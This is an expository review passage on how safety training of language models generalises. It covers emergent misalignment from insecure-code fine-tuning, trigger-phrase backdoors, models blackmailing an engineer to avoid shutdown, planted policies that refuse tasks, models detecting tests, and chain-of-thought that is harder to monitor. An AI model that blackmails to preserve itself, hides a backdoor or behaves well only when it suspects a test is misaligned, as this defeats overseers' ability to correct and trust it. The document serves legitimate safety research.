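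To predict these effects, Brown and Young describe an agent by a few numbers that determine its preferences, and calculate how training towards higher reward would change those numbers. A simplified version shows why a shared feature slows the learning of a new one. Suppose an agent adds up its values for an object's colour and shape and, by the formula above, reaches the object with probability p. The pressure to raise either value is proportional to p(1 − p). For an agent with no preference, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. An agent that already values crosses might reach a red cross with probability 0.99. In that case p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, so the pressure to value red is about 25 times weaker.

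The full method predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit it. However, the researchers knew in advance which features could matter in these mazes, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. It wrote, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same set. The researchers call this broad effect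 of narrow training emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So it mattered that the assistant supplied the flaws without being asked. In another experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and the resulting model was misaligned only when that phrase was present. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test such a model for a long time and find nothing wrong.

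One explanation is the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. As *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* summarises it, a language model learns many characters from its original training text, and later training changes how likely it is to adopt each one as an assistant.

Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of a well-meaning assistant over a malicious one. The malicious assistant supplies flawed code 90 per cent of the time, and the well-meaning one does so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so after three examples the odds are almost six to one in favour of malice. If the user asks for flawed code, both assistants supply it equally often and the odds do not change.

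This fits the control with the security class. It also fits the finding that models show less emergent misalignment when developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, a remedy known as inoculation prompting. But only a fifth of the answers were bad, and nearly all of them should have been if training had simply replaced one character with another.

Removing bad examples from the training data often fails to remove the unwanted behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's answers. Its unwanted behaviours included confusion about dates and, in a contrived scenario, blackmail. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed both behaviours, while deleting the prompts and their answers did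 not. Engels and Nanda conclude that much of the behaviour came from the model that wrote the answers, but could not identify which features of the remaining data passed it on.

### Predicting the side effects of training

June Hunter and colleagues, who wrote *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026), tested whether anyone can forecast such side effects. They chose 24 traits, among them cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and willingness to help with harmful requests. They then tried to strengthen one trait at a time in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version without chat training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods:

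- a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a score for the trait as the reward.

Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four. The base version had no system prompt, and the researchers did not test Nemotron with example answers in the prompt.

After each of the 240 runs, they measured the other traits as well. Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, gave each answer a score s from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted it to

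ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)).

This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. They averaged the results over the test questions and divided by the standard deviation for that trait. Side effects, meaning changes in this figure for traits that the run did not target, were typically about a quarter the size of the change in the targeted trait.

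The table shows how well various forecasts ranked the side effects of fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
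| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that targeted no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse experiment, training the second trait and measuring the first | 0.18 |

The best forecast of the side effects came from repeating the experiment on other models. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read descriptions of the tests but not the results, did about half as well. These findings suggest that developers could check for side effects by trying a dataset on a cheaper model before using it on the one they care about. This check would not explain the side effects, because it only measures them in another model.

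The average of a model's other runs reached 0.58 even though it uses no information about the trait in question, so much of the change must have come from fine-tuning itself. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change pointed strongly towards the base version, as if almost any fine-tuning had undone part of the chat training. The model refused fewer harmful requests, claimed to be sentient more often and showed less concern for the user.

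#### Harm from harmless traits

Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. It also made the models more punitive and less agreeable, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised their tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

Fine-tuning in general may explain part of the cooperation result, since the average change in compliance was already 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B. The models may also have learned more than cooperation from the example answers. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that natural answers never express only one trait, so they cannot fully separate the effects of the data from those of training. They ran each combination only once and relied on one judging model, although a second judge ranked a sample of answers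 very similarly.

Whatever the cause, a developer who fine-tuned a model on such data would get the side effect. Training a model to be malicious to see which harmless traits come with it would not have reliably exposed the danger either (last row of the table). This reverse experiment was much more informative for reinforcement learning, where the correlation was 0.56. The persona selection model does not explain why the two training methods differ.

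### Safety training that carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts by the AI company Anthropic to make good behaviour generalise. Claude 4 models had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in these tests they acted on their own with software tools.

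The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests, using only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked better when the answers also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons. In another dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

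| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of answers | – | 19% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the largest set of situations matching the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the advice was much less like the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in separate automated audits of its behaviour. Training on the matching situations improved the test scores, but did not improve the audit results by as much. Such training can leave developers worse off, because it removes the poor test scores that would have alerted them to the problem,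 while most of the problem remains.

In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the advice data hardly helped, so the choice of situation was not enough to produce the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from demonstrations alone. The comparisons support this, though better answers may differ from worse ones in more than their reasoning.

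The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried a simpler change, adding descriptions of software tools to existing conversations about harmful requests. The tools were no use for the task, but models trained on these conversations improved faster on the tests.

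Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues do not know in detail why their methods work, and their experiments mainly used small and medium-sized models.

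#### Less encouraging results

A similar experiment by OpenAI, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had much weaker effects. OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini and, after its initial training, trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

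The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the first two scored about equally, and both did somewhat better than the third. All three performed about the same when tested as agents. On one conversational test, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the copy that had read about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later, but has no firm explanation.

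The amount of text does not explain why OpenAI's results differ from Anthropic's, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories. The kind of text may matter more. OpenAI's documents described invented AIs in set scenarios, while many of Anthropic's described the character of Claude itself. Both companies' models behaved better in blackmail tests after training on text about good AIs.

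Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favourable view from within Anthropic. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports the methods that worked best after the researchers had tried many datasets, since a few successful methods do not show that training usually generalises well.

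In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these problems on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer automated audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked only on problems that existing benchmarks measure. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

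### Success in training, failure elsewhere

Safety training can also make behaviour worse outside the situations it covers. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with the model that could answer as Alice or Bob. Rewarding correct answers to questions with label A reduced its accuracy on label B to zero. When they instead trained the same mixed model on label B, it always answered as Bob and refused the questions labelled A. A developer who trained on either label would have seen steady improvement on that label.

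The effect appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of exam questions, and when Alice and Bob differed only in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

The equation behind their proof about tied policies shows how fast the one with more initial weight pulls ahead. Let w_i be the weight of policy i, r_i its average reward in training, and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Each weight depends on an underlying score, which training changes at the rate

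w_i (r_i − r̄).

Suppose a safe policy has weight 0.5, an unsafe one has weight 0.3, and both receive the full reward of 1. A useless policy has weight 0.2 and receives a reward of 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.8. The safe policy's score then rises at a rate of 0.10 and the unsafe policy's at 0.06.

As the useless policy disappears, r̄ approaches 1 and both rates shrink towards zero. An unsafe policy that earns full reward therefore loses ground more and more slowly, and developers cannot tell from the reward that it is still there.

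In a larger experiment with six kinds of task, the researchers built a model that, after training on any three, refused to do the other three. It imitates a deceptive model that learns during training which tasks belong to training, and so becomes more certain of when it is in real use. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the harmful policies themselves, and do not expect natural failures to look much like these models. The side effects that Hunter and colleagues found came from more ordinary fine-tuning, but were much less extreme.

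### From tests to real use

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently in use. Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that the answers are poor evidence of how agents built from the same model behave.

In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent inside the company would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a folder of files and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to notice that the upgrade meant its replacement and that the folder gave it an opportunity to act. It could also act in many ways, whereas the questionnaire allows only a yes or a no. A good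 answer therefore shows that the model can recognise the right choice when somebody sets it out. The paper acknowledges that its case is preliminary and that experiments are needed to determine how often answers and actions differ.

The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* are closer to real use, because the model acts in them. But a model may detect that even these are tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had detected when it was being tested, and was much better at this than earlier models.

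Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on situations like the blackmail test. Its score of almost zero on that test has at least three possible explanations. It may have become safer in general, it may have learned how to behave in that kind of scenario, or it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. The first is the least likely, because Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from this training.

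Researchers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore focused more on methods that inspect a model's internal activations.

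### Formal results and values

Three obstacles make it hard to apply the theory of length generalisation to these findings. The first is that "safe" has no agreed formal definition. A two-state automaton is enough to define parity, but Hunter and colleagues had to measure compliance with harmful requests using scores from another language model. Aligned-PAC uses many separate requirements instead of a single definition, but people still have to supply them.

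Whether a string belongs to a formal language depends only on the string, whereas, as the paper on questionnaires points out, the safety of an agent's output depends on what happens next. The same command to delete a folder may be harmless on a test machine and disastrous if the folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records.

The second obstacle is that changes of situation can't be measured on a single scale. A string of 100 symbols is twice as long as one of 50, but we have no such measure of how far a conversation is from an agent's task. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new metal fork of a similar design is a small change, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a large one. According to the post, most evaluations are near the small change, and the large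 one is like training a chatbot and hoping its behaviour will carry over to running the world.

The apparent similarity between training data and a test is also an unreliable guide to how well the training will work. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* looked less like the tests than the matching data did, but improved the test scores just as much with far less text. The model trained on the advice data also did better in the audits. A theorem that guaranteed good behaviour up to some distance from the training data would need a measure of distance that accounts for these results, and no one has found one.

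The third obstacle is that safety training starts from a pretrained model, whereas the idealised learner of Huang and colleagues simply chooses the simplest transformer that fits its examples. Hunter and colleagues used only 50 examples per trait, so most of what their models did afterwards must have come from earlier training. Ebtekar and colleagues' theory can account for this by treating the pretrained model as part of the learner's store of information. A behaviour is then easy to learn if it takes few extra bits to specify given the model. That would fit the effect of the name "Claude". However, nobody can calculate the number of bits, so the theory can explain such effects but can't predict them.

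#### The case for formal results

Formal results are most useful for rules that developers can state exactly. Suppose an agent may delete files only while it has permission, and the user can grant or withdraw permission at any time. In the agent's log, let b stand for granting permission, a for withdrawing it, and e for any other event. The agent has permission exactly when the last symbol other than e is b.

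This language has no C-RASP program, and Huang and colleagues found that transformers trained on short strings from it failed on longer ones. A developer therefore has a reason, before any accident, to expect trouble if the agent has to remember its permissions over a long log in a single pass. An ordinary two-state program can track the permissions and block the deletion.

Theorems about the limits of evidence also apply to safety training, because they don't depend on what "safe" means. For example, training data that never break a condition can't distinguish safe behaviour from saferous behaviour. A more direct reason to study length generalisation, according to AISI, is that a model would probably need it, among other things, to develop deceptive goals.

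Theories of training may help more than theories of architecture. The equation for mixtures of policies correctly describes which policy wins in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, and Brown and Young predicted preferences that no reward had specified. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and reports that experiments on language models confirmed it. Such measurements could replace some of the verbal arguments about why training produces bad behaviour.

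#### The case against

The permission example concerns an agent's ability to track its permissions. An agent that tracks them perfectly may still ignore them, and most of the failures in this section are of that kind. GPT-4o could write secure code both before and after Betley and colleagues trained it to write insecure code. The model that answered as Alice refused questions that it could answer under another label. A complete theory of what transformers can compute and learn would be consistent with both the good and the bad behaviour in all these cases.

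AISI notes that proofs about training methods such as debate often describe an equilibrium, a point at which no participant can gain by changing strategy. The guarantee applies only if training comes close enough to that point, and developers can't easily check whether it has.

The equation for mixtures is easier to test, but it requires a list of fixed policies and their weights. Barzdukas and colleagues could write that list because they had put Alice and Bob into the model themselves. For a model that has learned from a large part of the internet, nobody knows which policies belong on the list, and training may change the policies as well as their weights.
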